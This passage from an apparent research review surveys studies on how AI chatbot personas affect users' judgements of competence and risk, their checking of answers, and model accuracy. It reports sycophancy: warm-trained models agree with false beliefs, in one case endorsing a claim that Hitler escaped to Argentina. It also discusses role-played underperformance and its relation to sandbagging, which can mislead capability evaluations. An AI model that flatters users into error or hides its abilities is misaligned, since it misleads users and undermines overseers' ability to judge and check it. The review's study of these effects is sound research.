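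A rational style raised perceived competence by 0.36 points, while pessimism lowered it by 0.37. These effects are modest, since the three traits together explained only about 6% of the variation in competence ratings. The rational chatbots were supposed to appeal to statistics and research, and the emotional ones to personal stories, but all of them had instructions to invent realistic data or stories. The rational chatbots did use more numbers, but those numbers were invented, so better evidence doesn't explain their higher ratings.

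The authoritative style had no significant effect on perceived competence, but the experiment tested it poorly, so this is weak evidence that an authoritative manner makes no difference. In a separate check with 193 people, only 59% correctly identified whether a chatbot was authoritative or submissive, compared with 89% for optimistic or pessimistic. Only about a quarter recognised the optimistic, submissive versions as submissive. The researchers suggest that an optimistic tone may itself convey confidence. They also cite two earlier studies in which an assertive tone changed how many factual errors people thought a text contained.

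Participants then decided how much of an imaginary €10 to give to the charity. The amounts did not differ significantly between the eight versions. If anything, people gave slightly more when their chatbot was pessimistic (*p* = 0.05), although they considered the pessimistic chatbots less competent. Across all versions, people who rated their chatbot as more competent tended to donate more. Causation could run in either direction, or generous people may give kinder ratings, so this correlation does not show that making a chatbot seem more competent increases donations.

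### Adapting the style to the user

Developers can also match an assistant's manner to each user. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 people with some stock market experience to rank three drug companies as long-term investments. The companies were real but anonymous, and experts could have defended any order. Participants discussed their ranking with GPT-5.4, which argued for an order the researchers had assigned it in advance, and then ranked the companies again.

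For half the participants, the AI adapted its tone, length, punctuation and hedging to their scores on a personality test. The other half got plain statements in a flat tone. Participants noticed the adaptation, but it did not significantly change any of eight perceptions:

- the quality of the AI's responses
- whether its ranking was right
- its intelligence
- its likeability
- trust in its performance
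- trust in its morals
- willingness to return to it
- how much it had influenced them

The average intelligence rating was 4.18 out of 5 with the adapted style and 4.26 with the flat one. A rough 95% interval for the adapted style's effect on the rating is −0.30 to +0.14 points, which is fairly good evidence against a large increase. Rahman and colleagues also ran an analysis that they chose after collecting the data, and concluded that the style's effect on each of the eight perceptions was probably smaller than 0.4 standard deviations.

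However, this result concerns matching the AI's style to the participant's personality, not the effect of any particular style. A very extroverted participant got exclamation marks, interjections and emoji, while an introverted one got a more restrained style. If exuberance made the AI seem less intelligent and restraint made it seem more intelligent, the two effects could have cancelled out in the average.

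The researchers also varied whether the AI tied its arguments to the participant's life, such as their job, income and values, while keeping the recommendation and the evidence about the companies the same. With this tailoring, 59% of participants changed their ranking, compared with 35% without it, and their rankings moved closer to the AI's. They felt more influenced, but they did not rate the AI as significantly more intelligent, correct or trustworthy. People can therefore rely more on an AI without thinking it is more capable, and a survey of perceived capability would not detect the change.

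The people who disagreed with the AI most at the start showed a similar gap between opinion and action. They moved furthest towards its ranking, partly because they had the most room to move, but were less inclined to say it was right.

### Showing more functions

An interface can also signal an assistant's abilities. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, showed 270 Reddit users a discussion page with a built-in AI assistant. The assistant only summarised the post for some users, while for others it also tagged the topic and checked facts. Half of each group saw a short explanation of why the assistant had produced its output.

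People who saw three functions thought the assistant could do a wider range of things, but they did not reliably rate it as more intelligent. The explanation did not reliably affect perceived intelligence either. The experiment suggests that not every sign of ability automatically raises people's estimates of general intelligence, though it varied features of the interface rather than a persona, and participants saw only a brief display.

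Participants who saw the assistant as more like a person were also more likely to think it had their interests at heart. After controlling for perceived intelligence, the researchers found no reliable link between seeing it as a person and believing it was capable. These correlations come from one survey, but they fit the experiments in which a warm manner raised ratings of warmth without changing ratings of competence. A friendly persona may reassure an overseer more about an AI's intentions than about its accuracy.

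### Assistants that agree with the user

Eder and colleagues found that an assistant's opinions affected how competent it seemed more than its personality did. They randomly assigned GPT-5 to argue for or against a proposal, such as higher taxes for the rich, and participants rated it as more competent when it shared their view. The standardised effect was 0.19, while a personality like the participant's own had no significant effect (−0.06). Participants also found GPT-5 more persuasive when it agreed with them, although it changed their opinions more when it disagreed.

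It can be reasonable for users to think an assistant is more capable when it agrees with them. Suppose a strong assistant takes the right side of a factual question 90% of the time and a weak one 50% of the time. A user is 80% sure of their own view and thinks their assistant is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong assistant will agree with this user 74% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), and a weak one 50% of the time. Agreement should therefore raise the user's estimate of the chance that the assistant is strong from 50% to about 60%, and disagreement should lower it to about 34%.

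The inference fails if the assistant agrees with everyone, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) measured both its effect on accuracy and users' reactions to it. They tested GPT-5.4-mini with an "objective" persona, which put accuracy before agreement, with soft and hard sycophantic personas, and with no persona as a baseline.

These personas changed the model's performance as well as its manner. On one test, the model agreed with a user's stated opinion 54.8% of the time with the objective persona, 71.7% at baseline and 89.5% with the hard-sycophantic persona. On another, a simulated user repeatedly pressed the model to accept a wrong or alternative answer to a factual question. The model scored 81.9% with the objective persona, 59.6% at baseline and 8.7% with the hard-sycophantic persona.

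People then used the four versions in two studies. In one, 200 people discussed policy questions such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics. In the other, 198 people got feedback on emails they had written. Participants rated the objective persona as significantly less respectful and satisfying than any of the others, and as less trustworthy than the baseline, which gave way far more easily on factual questions.

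Participants had little opportunity to see that difference, because a policy debate has no set of correct answers to check against. Their ratings show how people judge an assistant when they can't see how accurate it is, so they aren't evidence that people would knowingly choose a less accurate one. Respect and satisfaction are also poor measures of apparent capability, since someone may find a blunt assistant unpleasant but capable.

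The two sycophantic personas did not receive significantly better ratings than the baseline, possibly because the baseline already agreed with users so often that extra flattery added little. The persona also had no significant effect on the quality of the finished emails or on how often people changed their opinions. Each study had only about 50 people per persona, so modest differences could have gone undetected.

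### Humour, emoji and childlike characters

Humour could make an AI seem more or less capable. A well-judged joke takes skill with language and some grasp of the situation, so it may make an AI seem cleverer. Khadpe and colleagues cite interviews in which users of voice assistants such as Alexa began to expect more of the system after coming across its built-in jokes, then were disappointed when they discovered its limits. A self-deprecating joke might instead lower expectations.

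*The Artificial Personality Model* (Dregger, Petz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between affiliative humour, which puts people at ease, aggressive humour, which teases or mocks them, and self-defeating humour, which makes the system itself the butt of the joke. The coding assistant described earlier, which jokes about its silly mistakes, uses self-defeating humour.

In the experiment, 172 people chatted in German with a film recommender based on GPT-4o. Three groups each got one of the kinds of humour, a fourth got a serious persona and a fifth got the model with no persona. The last two groups make it possible to separate the effect of jokes from the effect of having a persona. Afterwards, participants rated their satisfaction, enjoyment and sense of being with someone.

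Users also answered 90 questions about the chatbot's personality. Their answers about humour formed a separate cluster from those about helpfulness and the quality of the interaction, so people apparently do not treat "funny" and "useful" as the same quality. But how ratings vary together does not establish whether making a chatbot funnier changes how able it seems. Film recommendations are also largely a matter of taste, so users had few errors to look for.

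A joke may matter more just after a mistake. *Toward Study on the Effects of Robot's Humorous Apology* (2026) describes an online experiment in which a robot makes an error while sorting boxes with a participant, then gives either a standard apology or a humorous one. Participants rate their trust, how far it has recovered and how serious the error seemed. If a joke makes errors seem less serious, the overseer will expect to lose less by missing one. Under the checking rule used earlier, the overseer may then stop checking even if they don't think errors have become rarer.

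Experiments often combine emoji with other features. In the stock experiment, they were one part of the style for extroverted users. *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (2025) varied them separately from the chatbot's name and picture ("Jamie" or "AI-Bot-002") and from how much emotion it expressed. But it studied how willing people are to help a chatbot, not how competent they think it is.

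The toddler label is the closest these experiments come to a childlike persona, and it was only a few words before an ordinary text chat. A high voice, a cartoon face or babyish grammar would remind users of the persona in every exchange, so they might not have the pleasant surprise that followed the toddler label. Khadpe and colleagues warn that visual cues could have strong effects of their own, and cite evidence that people see agents with female voices as friendlier but less intelligent. A child's voice might also make an agent seem warmer but less capable.

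### Whether a friendly manner reduces checking

Most of these experiments recorded ratings, intentions or final choices, which are poor measures of vigilance. Conversation length is also a poor measure, because people may talk longer to question the AI carefully or just because they enjoy its company. People wrote more to the travel agent when its label was warm (101 words, compared with 82), and Khadpe and colleagues noticed that they also asked more questions about what it could do. The extroverted GPT-5 drew slightly longer conversations than the introverted one, but matching the AI's style to the user shortened the stock discussions from 12.7 messages to 11.5.

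Liao and Sundar's Penn State experiment found that people trusted a more conversational chatbot more, and it also recorded whether they checked its answers. Each participant sent a ready-made question to what they believed was a new AI health assistant, which replied with false information in either a more or a less conversational style. One false claim was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. McVerry reports that the researchers attribute the extra trust to a personable chatbot weakening the usual belief that machines lack intuition and a human touch.

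Because the assistant always gave false information, the experiment cannot show whether a conversational style makes people worse at telling true answers from false ones. The style may instead make them more inclined to believe everything, including correct advice they would otherwise have doubted.

The researchers also compared four ways of handling verification:

- a small icon warning that the information might be wrong
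- a button that users had to click to check the information before going on
- a button that they could click if they wanted to
- no verification at all

The warning icon alone did not reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button to check. When clicking was optional, sceptical people may have been more likely to click, which could explain part of that difference. The compulsory button gives a fairer test because credulous people had to click it too.

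McVerry does not report whether the share of people who chose to check, nearly half overall, was lower with the more conversational chatbot. That comparison would show whether the style made people less vigilant. For example, if half of users check and accept 10% of false answers, while the other half don't check and accept 60%, users accept 35% of false answers overall. If a friendlier style raises acceptance among those who don't check to 70%, the total rises to 40%. If it instead cuts the share who check from 50% to 30%, the total rises to 45%, even though the answers are no more convincing to those who don't check.

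## Experiments and surveys on how risky an AI seems

Checking a chatbot's answers protects a user from false ones, but an AI can do harm even when all its answers are right. A bank customer who asks a chatbot where to invest savings could lose money by following bad advice. The chatbot could also give good advice but leak the customer's account details. The model behind it might also be able to help a criminal break into the bank's systems, even if it never misleads this customer or leaks their details.

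People can make three separate judgements about an AI's risk: how risky it is to follow its advice, how much of a security risk it is to use, and how dangerous its capabilities are. A friendly voice might make the advice seem safer without changing how people judge the security risk. An overseer who underrates the risk of following the advice checks it too little, while one who underrates the danger of the system's capabilities leaves out safeguards. Studies of "perceived risk" usually measure only one of these judgements, so their results are weak evidence about the other two.

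### A financial adviser called David

Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, studied the risk of following advice. They had 1,256 people, most of them American, ask a simulated AI adviser how to invest their savings. The adviser replied with a specific recommendation. It came in eight versions, which combined three features:

- a picture of a computer or a photograph of a person
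- the name "bot#156" or "David"
- distant, procedural language or friendly language with small talk

Participants then rated how humanlike the adviser seemed, how much they trusted it, and how risky it would be to follow its recommendation. The researchers measured cognitive trust separately from affective trust, which rests on warmth and goodwill.

The features made little difference to how humanlike the adviser seemed. Friendly language added 0.29 points on a seven-point scale and the photograph added 0.20, while the name added almost nothing. Neither kind of trust differed significantly between the eight versions. Reani and colleagues do not report whether perceived risk differed between the versions, which would be the most direct test of whether a humanlike adviser makes its advice seem safer.

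The lack of an effect on trust fits an earlier study. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) showed 954 people pairs of fictional products, such as two legal advice tools. They described one product in each pair, chosen at random, in humanlike terms, with verbs such as "know" or "decide", and the other in mechanical terms. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the product described in humanlike terms.

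### How trust was related to perceived risk

Reani and colleagues relied on mediation analysis, which splits the relationship between two variables into a path through a third variable and a remaining direct path. For each extra point of perceived humanlikeness, cognitive trust was 0.218 points higher. For each extra point of cognitive trust, perceived risk was 0.320 points lower. Multiplying these gives a path through trust of about −0.07. But the direct path was positive, at 0.154, so the total was

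$$0.154 + 0.218 \times (-0.320) \approx 0.084$$

People who found the adviser more humanlike thought its advice slightly riskier overall. The researchers conclude that humanlikeness reduces perceived risk through trust, but that path was smaller than the one linking humanlikeness to higher perceived risk.

In their abstract, they attribute this reduction to both kinds of trust, but their results support only cognitive trust. People who found the adviser more humanlike had more affective trust in it, but those with more affective trust saw slightly more risk, if anything (*p* = 0.048). That link was not significant in a second analysis.

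The pattern differed for people who rated their own financial knowledge highly. The table compares participants one standard deviation below and above the average for self-rated knowledge. Each figure is the difference in perceived risk for one extra point of perceived humanlikeness.

| | Low knowledge | High knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Path through cognitive trust | −0.093 | −0.060 |
| Remaining direct path | 0.042 | 0.161 |

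Without affective trust, the rows add up to about −0.05 for people with low knowledge and +0.10 for people with high knowledge. Reani and colleagues suggest that knowledgeable people may take friendliness as a sign of selling rather than careful analysis. The evidence that the direct path depends on knowledge is borderline. The relevant term was not significant in the main regression, and its p-value was just above or just below 5% in later analyses. Participants also rated their own knowledge, so the high-knowledge group may have been more confident without being more expert.

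All of these associations are small. The fully humanlike adviser scored 0.57 points higher for humanlikeness than the fully machinelike one. If the overall association of 0.084 were entirely causal, that difference would raise perceived risk by only about 0.05 points out of 7.

### Why mediation is weaker evidence of cause

Random assignment makes the groups similar on average before anyone meets the adviser. If their average ratings differ by more than chance would explain, the design caused the difference. But the researchers could not randomly assign people to *find* the adviser humanlike or to trust it. The eight designs explained only 1.6% of the variation in perceived humanlikeness, so the mediation analysis mostly compares people rather than advisers.

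Differences between people can make humanlikeness appear to lower perceived risk by raising trust, even if it has no effect. Suppose half the participants love technology and would rate any adviser 5 for humanlikeness, 5 for trust and 3 for risk, while the other half would give any adviser 3, 3 and 4. Across the whole group, higher humanlikeness ratings would go with higher trust, and higher trust with lower perceived risk, even though making the adviser more humanlike would not change anyone's ratings.

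Causation could also run the other way, because someone who already thinks an investment is safe may trust the adviser for recommending it. Participants gave all their ratings in one session after the conversation, so it is impossible to tell from the data which opinion they formed first. Reani and colleagues acknowledge that they found only associations, and that stronger causal claims may require an experiment that changes trust directly.

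Studies that varied how humanlike a machine seemed did not consistently find higher or lower perceived risk. In research by Kim and McGill (2011), humanlike gambling machines seemed riskier to people who felt powerless and less risky to people who felt powerful. In a 2022 banking study by Aubel and colleagues, perceived risk did not rise or fall steadily as a service robot looked more human.

### The chance of an error and its cost

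The risk people see in following advice depends on how often they think it is wrong and how much they would lose from an error, as in the checking rule used earlier. A single risk rating, like the one for the financial adviser, combines the two.

In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024) had 2,165 American participants put 20 set questions about medicines, health, careers, travel and cooking to a simulated language model. Everyone received the same answers, but about half the participants also heard a computer-generated voice read them aloud. The answers began with "Here's what I found" for some people and "Here's what the system found" for others. After each answer, participants rated its accuracy and how risky a wrong answer would be, and said whether they would check it elsewhere.

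The voice raised ratings of accuracy but had no significant overall effect on ratings of risk or on the intention to check. This makes sense, because a voice may change how likely an error seems, but not the harm a wrong dose of medicine would do. People could still become less guarded. If a voice lowers the error rate people expect from 10% to 8%, the harm they expect falls by a fifth, and a question about the severity of an error would not measure that drop.

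Answers about medicines seemed more accurate and less risky when the AI said "I", while answers about careers seemed less accurate and riskier. A pronoun cannot change the harm from a wrong dose, so the result for medicines would be purely an effect of presentation. But the statistical model measured the effect for each topic relative to the average across all five, so a fall for one topic had to come with a rise elsewhere. The average effect was not significant. Cohn and colleagues speculate that saying "I" made the AI sound like an expert when the answer contained detailed drug information, and like someone giving an opinion when it was about careers.

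In this experiment, the voice was the only cue that made the system seem more humanlike, and it did not change the risk ratings. The pronoun changed some of the ratings but did not make the system seem more humanlike. Reani and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they cite the experiment as showing "a clear effect of anthropomorphism on risk perception".

### Voice assistants and security

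*Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks* (KU News, October 2026) describes a University of Kansas survey of 277 people who used voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa. Users who found their assistant more humanlike enjoyed it more, and those who enjoyed it more saw less security risk in using it and were less inclined to give it up. Humanlikeness was not directly linked to lower perceived risk. Andrew Chen, one of the researchers, also reports that perceived risk fell at an increasing rate as people felt more comfortable.

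Chen says people tend to trust a friendly or attractive system and "forget about the security risk". The survey is weak evidence for this because it did not randomly assign people to assistants. Someone who worries that a device is recording private conversations will probably enjoy it less, so the worry could reduce the enjoyment rather than the reverse. The survey also left out anyone whose worries had kept them from using an assistant.

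A randomised experiment could give people the same assistant with either a lively or a flat voice and record which permissions they grant it. This would measure the precautions people take as well as how risky they think the assistant is.

### Changing metaphors for AI

In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied whether the public had come to see AI as more humanlike over time. They asked about 1,000 Americans in each of 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024 to complete the sentence "AI is like ... because ...". They recruited over 12,000 people and kept 11,790 metaphors. The most common compared AI to a tool (10%), a brain (10%) or a search engine (9%), while 0.5% compared it to a thief.

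The researchers used language models to score the metaphors. A metaphor counted as humanlike if "he" or "she" fitted the sentence better than "it". They scored warmth and competence by how close the metaphor's meaning was to lists of words that express those qualities. Over the period, the share of humanlike metaphors rose by 34% and average warmth rose by 41%, while average competence fell by 8%. Comparisons to teachers, friends and assistants became more common, while comparisons to computers and search engines became less common.

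These are relative changes, so a 34% increase would take a share of 20% to about 27%. The fall in competence may reflect a change in the kind of comparison people made, rather than a lower estimate of AI's ability. Words such as "computer" score high on competence and words such as "friend" score lower, so comparing AI to a friend instead of a computer would reduce the score.

People can also describe AI warmly while seeing it as dangerous. One participant compared AI to a dog that can be gentle and loving but might suddenly bite, and the scoring method rated this as warm. Cheng and colleagues found that people with warmer metaphors reported more trust in AI and more willingness to adopt it, but they did not measure any of the three risk judgements. They also surveyed different people each month while new AI products were appearing, so they cannot tell whether the changes came from the products'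 manner, their abilities, news coverage or people's own use.

### Forecasts that were too low

Judging how dangerous AI could be requires estimating its abilities, and recent forecasts suggest that most people have underestimated them. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders mostly overestimated it slightly.

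Todd expected faster AI progress than most people did, but still underestimated it. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, though formally validating the result could take several years.

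Some forecasts were accurate or too high. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, predicted faster progress than has occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, estimated that progress on its measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as predicted. They later revised this to about 75%. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

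The scores can't show whether friendly chatbots and their silly mistakes caused the low forecasts, because forecasters had to predict future models. They could judge today's AI perfectly and still be wrong about the rate of progress. Suppose AI can now do tasks that take a person one hour. Someone who expects that length to double every seven months will predict tasks of about 6 hours in 18 months. If it doubles every four months instead, the actual length will be about 23 hours.

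Todd gives two explanations for his own errors, neither of which involves how a chatbot sounds. In early 2025 he did not know whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would continue, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old and new trends. He also failed to appreciate that, on the curve benchmark scores were following, going from 2% to 4% was as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

The public and the AI researchers had access to the same public chatbots, yet their forecasts differed. To test whether presentation contributed, researchers could show randomly chosen forecasters the same work by an AI in either a playful or a serious style and compare their predictions.

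### Judgements of danger and support for restrictions

The experiments closest to such a test varied what people read about an AI's nature. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 2,702 Americans in total. Participants read about Corion, an imaginary assistant that does calculations and summarises information. In the autonomous version, Corion switched itself on when a breeze cooled the room and decided to read about wind instead of doing its calculations. In the sentient version, it felt intense pleasure at the breeze. Other versions lacked these capacities.

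Participants then said how much they agreed that AI may be harmful, for example to future generations, and whether they supported bans on some advanced developments. In the first experiment, describing Corion as autonomous raised perceived harm by about half a point out of 7. It had no significant effect on support for bans in that experiment or in the two later ones that varied autonomy.

Perceived harm may still affect support for bans despite these null results. In the first experiment, autonomy raised perceived harm by 0.28 standard deviations, and the correlation between perceived harm and support for bans was 0.51. If support rose in proportion, it would increase by 0.28 × 0.51, or about 0.14 standard deviations. The observed increase was 0.12, close to that but too small for an experiment with 254 people to detect reliably.

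Describing AI as sentient increased support for bans in one experiment, reduced it in the next, and had no effect in the last and largest. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that the change from an increase to a reduction may be due to news coverage after the release of ChatGPT or to explicitly separating sentience from autonomy.

The sentient Corion had moods that ranged from mild irritation to intense excitement, so it has something in common with an expressive persona. But participants read statements of fact about its capacities and never talked to it. People have good reason to fear an AI more if it really can change its own goals, so the effect of autonomy is not a distortion caused by presentation. The questions were also about AI in general, and someone could think Corion harmless but worry about other systems.

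A friendly persona might reduce support for restrictions on AI by increasing trust. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found strong public support for slowing or banning some AI development, and people who had less trust in AI companies and technologies were more supportive. But the survey did not vary any AI's persona, and people may distrust AI companies for reasons that a pleasant chatbot would not change.

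| Study | What differed | Judgement measured |
|---|---|---|
| Reani and colleagues | Adviser's picture, name and language (randomised) | Risk of following advice |
| Cohn and colleagues | Voice and pronoun (randomised) | Accuracy of advice and cost of an error |
| University of Kansas | Users' views of their own assistants | Security risk of use |
| Cheng and colleagues | Month of the survey | None of the three; trust and willingness to adopt |
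| Todd | Forecasters | None of the three; future abilities |
| Pauketat and colleagues | Autonomy and sentience (randomised) | Harm from AI in general and support for bans |

No published experiment appears to have varied an AI's persona or playfulness and measured how dangerous people thought its abilities were, or how tightly they wanted to restrict it. The idea that people see a playful assistant as too harmless to need safeguards is plausible but apparently untested.

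An experiment could test this with the coding assistant described earlier. Participants would watch the assistant complete the same tasks, with the same errors, in either a playful or a sober style. They would then estimate the hardest attack it could carry out and the chance that it would attempt one, and decide whether to give it the password to the live database. Researchers should ask the first two questions separately because a warm manner seems to affect beliefs about an AI's intentions more than beliefs about its competence. Participants might give a playful assistant the password because they think it is incapable of an attack or too nice to try one. Evidence of what it can do would correct the first mistake but might not correct the second.

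## Tests of models whose manner has been changed by training or prompting

Researchers can show people the same work in a playful or a sober style by preparing both versions in advance, but a developer who wants a working assistant to sound playful has to change the system that produces the answers. As the hesitant answers about the carts showed, a prompt that sets the tone can also affect the reasoning, because a language model generates each word based on all the text before it. Further training can also affect the reasoning, because it changes the same network the model uses to recall facts and reason.

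This means that an overseer who ignores the style can also go wrong. Suppose an assistant gets 12% of questions wrong, and its developer trains a friendlier version that gets 19% wrong. If a user finds answers worth checking only when the error rate is above 15%, they were right not to check the original but should check the new version. A user who treats the friendliness as irrelevant and carries on as before will check too little, even though the tone never persuaded them of anything. Many users might well do this, since in most of the experiments described earlier a warmer manner barely changed how competent a chatbot seemed.

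### Training models to sound warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, retrained five models from 2024, ranging from the small Llama 8B to GPT-4o. They took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's 3,667 replies to sound warmer, with more empathy, informality and validation, under instructions to keep the meaning and facts the same. They then fine-tuned each model, training it further to imitate the new replies.

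The original and warm versions of each model answered the same questions in free text. The warm versions made more errors on all four sets of questions:

- 8.6 percentage points more on medicine
- 8.4 points more on common misconceptions
- 5.4 points more on conspiracy theories and other disinformation
- 4.9 points more on trivia

Error rates rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points after adjusting for differences between models and tasks. The original rates ranged from 4% to 35%, and the average relative increase was about 60%.

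Accounts of the study often give a bigger rise of 10 to 30 points, the range in its abstract and in the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*. Individual models may have done that badly in some conditions, but the reported averages exceed 10 points only when the user's message contains more than a question. The gap between warm and original models was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, 11 points when the user stated a false belief (as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London."), and 12.1 points when a message combined a false belief with emotion. The gap shrank to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration or deference towards the model.

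Overall, the warm models were about 40% more likely to agree with a false belief. One example from the University of Oxford is a question about whether Hitler escaped to Argentina in 1945. The original model replied that he had killed himself in his Berlin bunker. The warm one invited the user to explore an "intriguing piece of history" and said declassified documents supported the claim that he escaped.

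Some of the tests that developers commonly run would have missed the change. The warm models did about as well as the originals on school mathematics problems and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The models also refused harmful requests about as often as before. The larger ones had apparently kept their knowledge but used it less reliably in open conversation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as the difference between competence, what a model is capable of, and performance, how it uses that capacity on a particular occasion. An evaluator who tests a model in exam format, or before its developer adds a friendly personality, learns about its competence but may badly misjudge how it will perform for users.

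### Whether warmth itself causes the errors

Any further training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on a cold version of the same conversations, with direct, concise and unemotional replies. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the originals' to 13 below. They made fewer errors than the warm models throughout, and the difference was significant in 79% of the comparisons. This is good evidence that training on the conversations alone did not cause the warm models' extra errors. But the cold replies were more direct, so some of the cold models' advantage may come from stating the answer plainly.

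Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, added a comparison that the first study lacked. They trained three small open models on 15,870 ChatGPT conversations in either their original wording or a warm rewrite. On the trivia, misconception and medical questions that both teams used, accuracy fell by an average of 6.3 points after training on the original wording and 5.9 points after training on the warm rewrite. The researchers conclude that the root cause was the mismatch between chat conversations and test questions, not warmth.

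Their results do not settle the matter. If the mismatch were the whole explanation, cold training should have done similar harm, but it did not. Shi and colleagues used nearly ten times as many conversations and smaller models, which may lose more from any retraining. They also used multiple-choice questions for two of the three subjects, although the first study suggests the harm appears mainly in free conversation. Their sycophancy test could hardly have detected a change for the worse, because the untrained models already agreed with the user 94% to 96% of the time. Neither team trained warm, cold and unaltered versions side by side, which would be the clearest test.

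A second experiment by Shi and colleagues suggests that constant warmth does harm. They trained the same models on 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions. This time, warm training barely lowered scores in mathematics or trivia, but on a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, the three models' scores fell from 50% to 27%, from 31% to 22% and from 68% to 55%. When the tone varied with the subject, so that only emotional support got a warm reply, the models scored 42%, 51% and 62%. The test has 125 questions, so the smallest of these differences could be chance.

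Prompts can also raise or lower performance. An instruction to be warm in every reply cut GPT-4o mini's trivia score from 73% to 62%. The same instruction cut Llama 8B's medical reasoning score from 43% to 22% but raised its mathematics score from 39% to 65%, possibly because the detailed prompt gave its reasoning some structure. An overseer therefore cannot correct for warmth by a fixed amount, because even the direction of the effect depends on the model and the task.

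Such instructions also affect newer models. *FIGS* (2026) reports tests of eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, with and without a prompt to put accuracy first. The prompt made all eight less sycophantic, but it also made seven of them fail more often to validate users when validation was appropriate. About half of the new failures were severe. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) reports that training models to seem more human had mixed effects. The smallest model got worse at following instructions and at answering questions about a text, while other models got better at resisting misleading users but worse at handling uncertain facts.

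### Models playing children

Some personas require poor performance. In *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities* (2024), Milička, Marklová and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, both from 2023, play children aged one to six in 1,296 conversations with a parent. In one task, the parent uses puppets to tell a story about Maxi, who puts his chocolate in a cupboard and goes out. While he is out, his mother moves it to a drawer. The parent asks where Maxi will look for it when he comes back. The right answer is the cupboard, because Maxi did not see his mother move the chocolate. Three-year-olds often get this wrong, but most children get it right from about age four.

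The models answered correctly more often and used more complex language when they played older children. A model playing a one-year-old might say "Cup-cup! Choco!" The models were usually right when they played six-year-olds, which shows they could do the task. GPT-4 often performed better than its character should have, solving the chocolate problem even when it played a one-year-old.

In one conversation, the model added a note to its reply, explaining that a two-year-old doesn't understand that Maxi has missed the move and so would expect him to look in the cupboard. The cupboard is the correct answer, so the model had apparently tried to simulate a child who fails the task, but gave the right answer by accident.

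These tasks are well known, and the models' training data probably included the ages at which children pass them. The models may have been reproducing a textbook account of development, which is easier than working out what a child would think. The result still shows that a model playing one role can fail a task that it can do in another.

A failure by a model playing a less capable character is poor evidence about what the model can do. Suppose a capable model playing a toddler fails a problem 80% of the time, while a model that cannot do such problems fails 95% of the time. An evaluator who starts at even odds and sees a failure should still give the model a 46% chance of being capable (0.80/(0.80 + 0.95)). If the capable model fails only 10% of the time as an ordinary assistant, a failure in that role lowers the chance to about 10%. A success in the toddler role is more useful evidence,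 since it raises the chance to 80% (0.20/(0.20 + 0.05)).

Milička and colleagues argue that the ordinary helpful assistant is also a persona, so every test of a model partly tests how well the examiner can find a persona that suits the task. The model is doing what the prompt asks, and need not be holding back for strategic reasons, as it would be in sandbagging.

More recent models are worse at playing children in some tests. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, gave models reading tests that 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6 had taken. The pupils got 68.7% of the questions right. GPT-5.4 got 97.4% right when told to answer as a typical fifth-grader who might make mistakes. Among Gemini models, the stronger one fitted the role less well, scoring 98.5% against 97.2% for a lighter one.

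The instructions may explain part of this. If most pupils get a question right, the right answer is also the typical pupil's answer. A model that gives the typical answer every time will therefore score close to 100%, although a typical pupil does not. But other researchers report the same problem, which *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (2026) and *HACHIMI-II* (2026) both call "competence leakage", meaning that the model's own ability shows through the role. The method in *HACHIMI-II* has the model predict, in the third person, what a particular learner will do next, instead of playing the learner. The resulting spread of scores was 2.4 to 8.4 times closer to that of real students than the spread from the best competing method.

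Playing a child can still lower a model's score on harder questions. Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 4*, gave models difficult academic tests and found that the personas of a layperson, a young child or a toddler often reduced accuracy. A strong model may have enough ability to spare on an easy reading test, but not on a hard problem, to score just as well in a childish role.

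In the travel experiment described earlier, human workers wrote the replies, so the toddler label could change only what people expected. Telling a real model to be a toddler may also make its answers worse. If the model then fails at a hard task, an overseer should repeat the task without the persona before concluding that the model cannot do it.

### Expert personas

Users and developers often tell a model that it is a world-class physicist or an experienced tax lawyer. Penn Today notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all encouraged users to assign such roles. Basil and colleagues found that these roles did not reliably improve accuracy on their academic tests, and that assigning expertise in the wrong field sometimes reduced it. Lennart Meincke, one of the researchers, said that when language models first came out, people had expected personas to help a lot, "but it matters less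 today".

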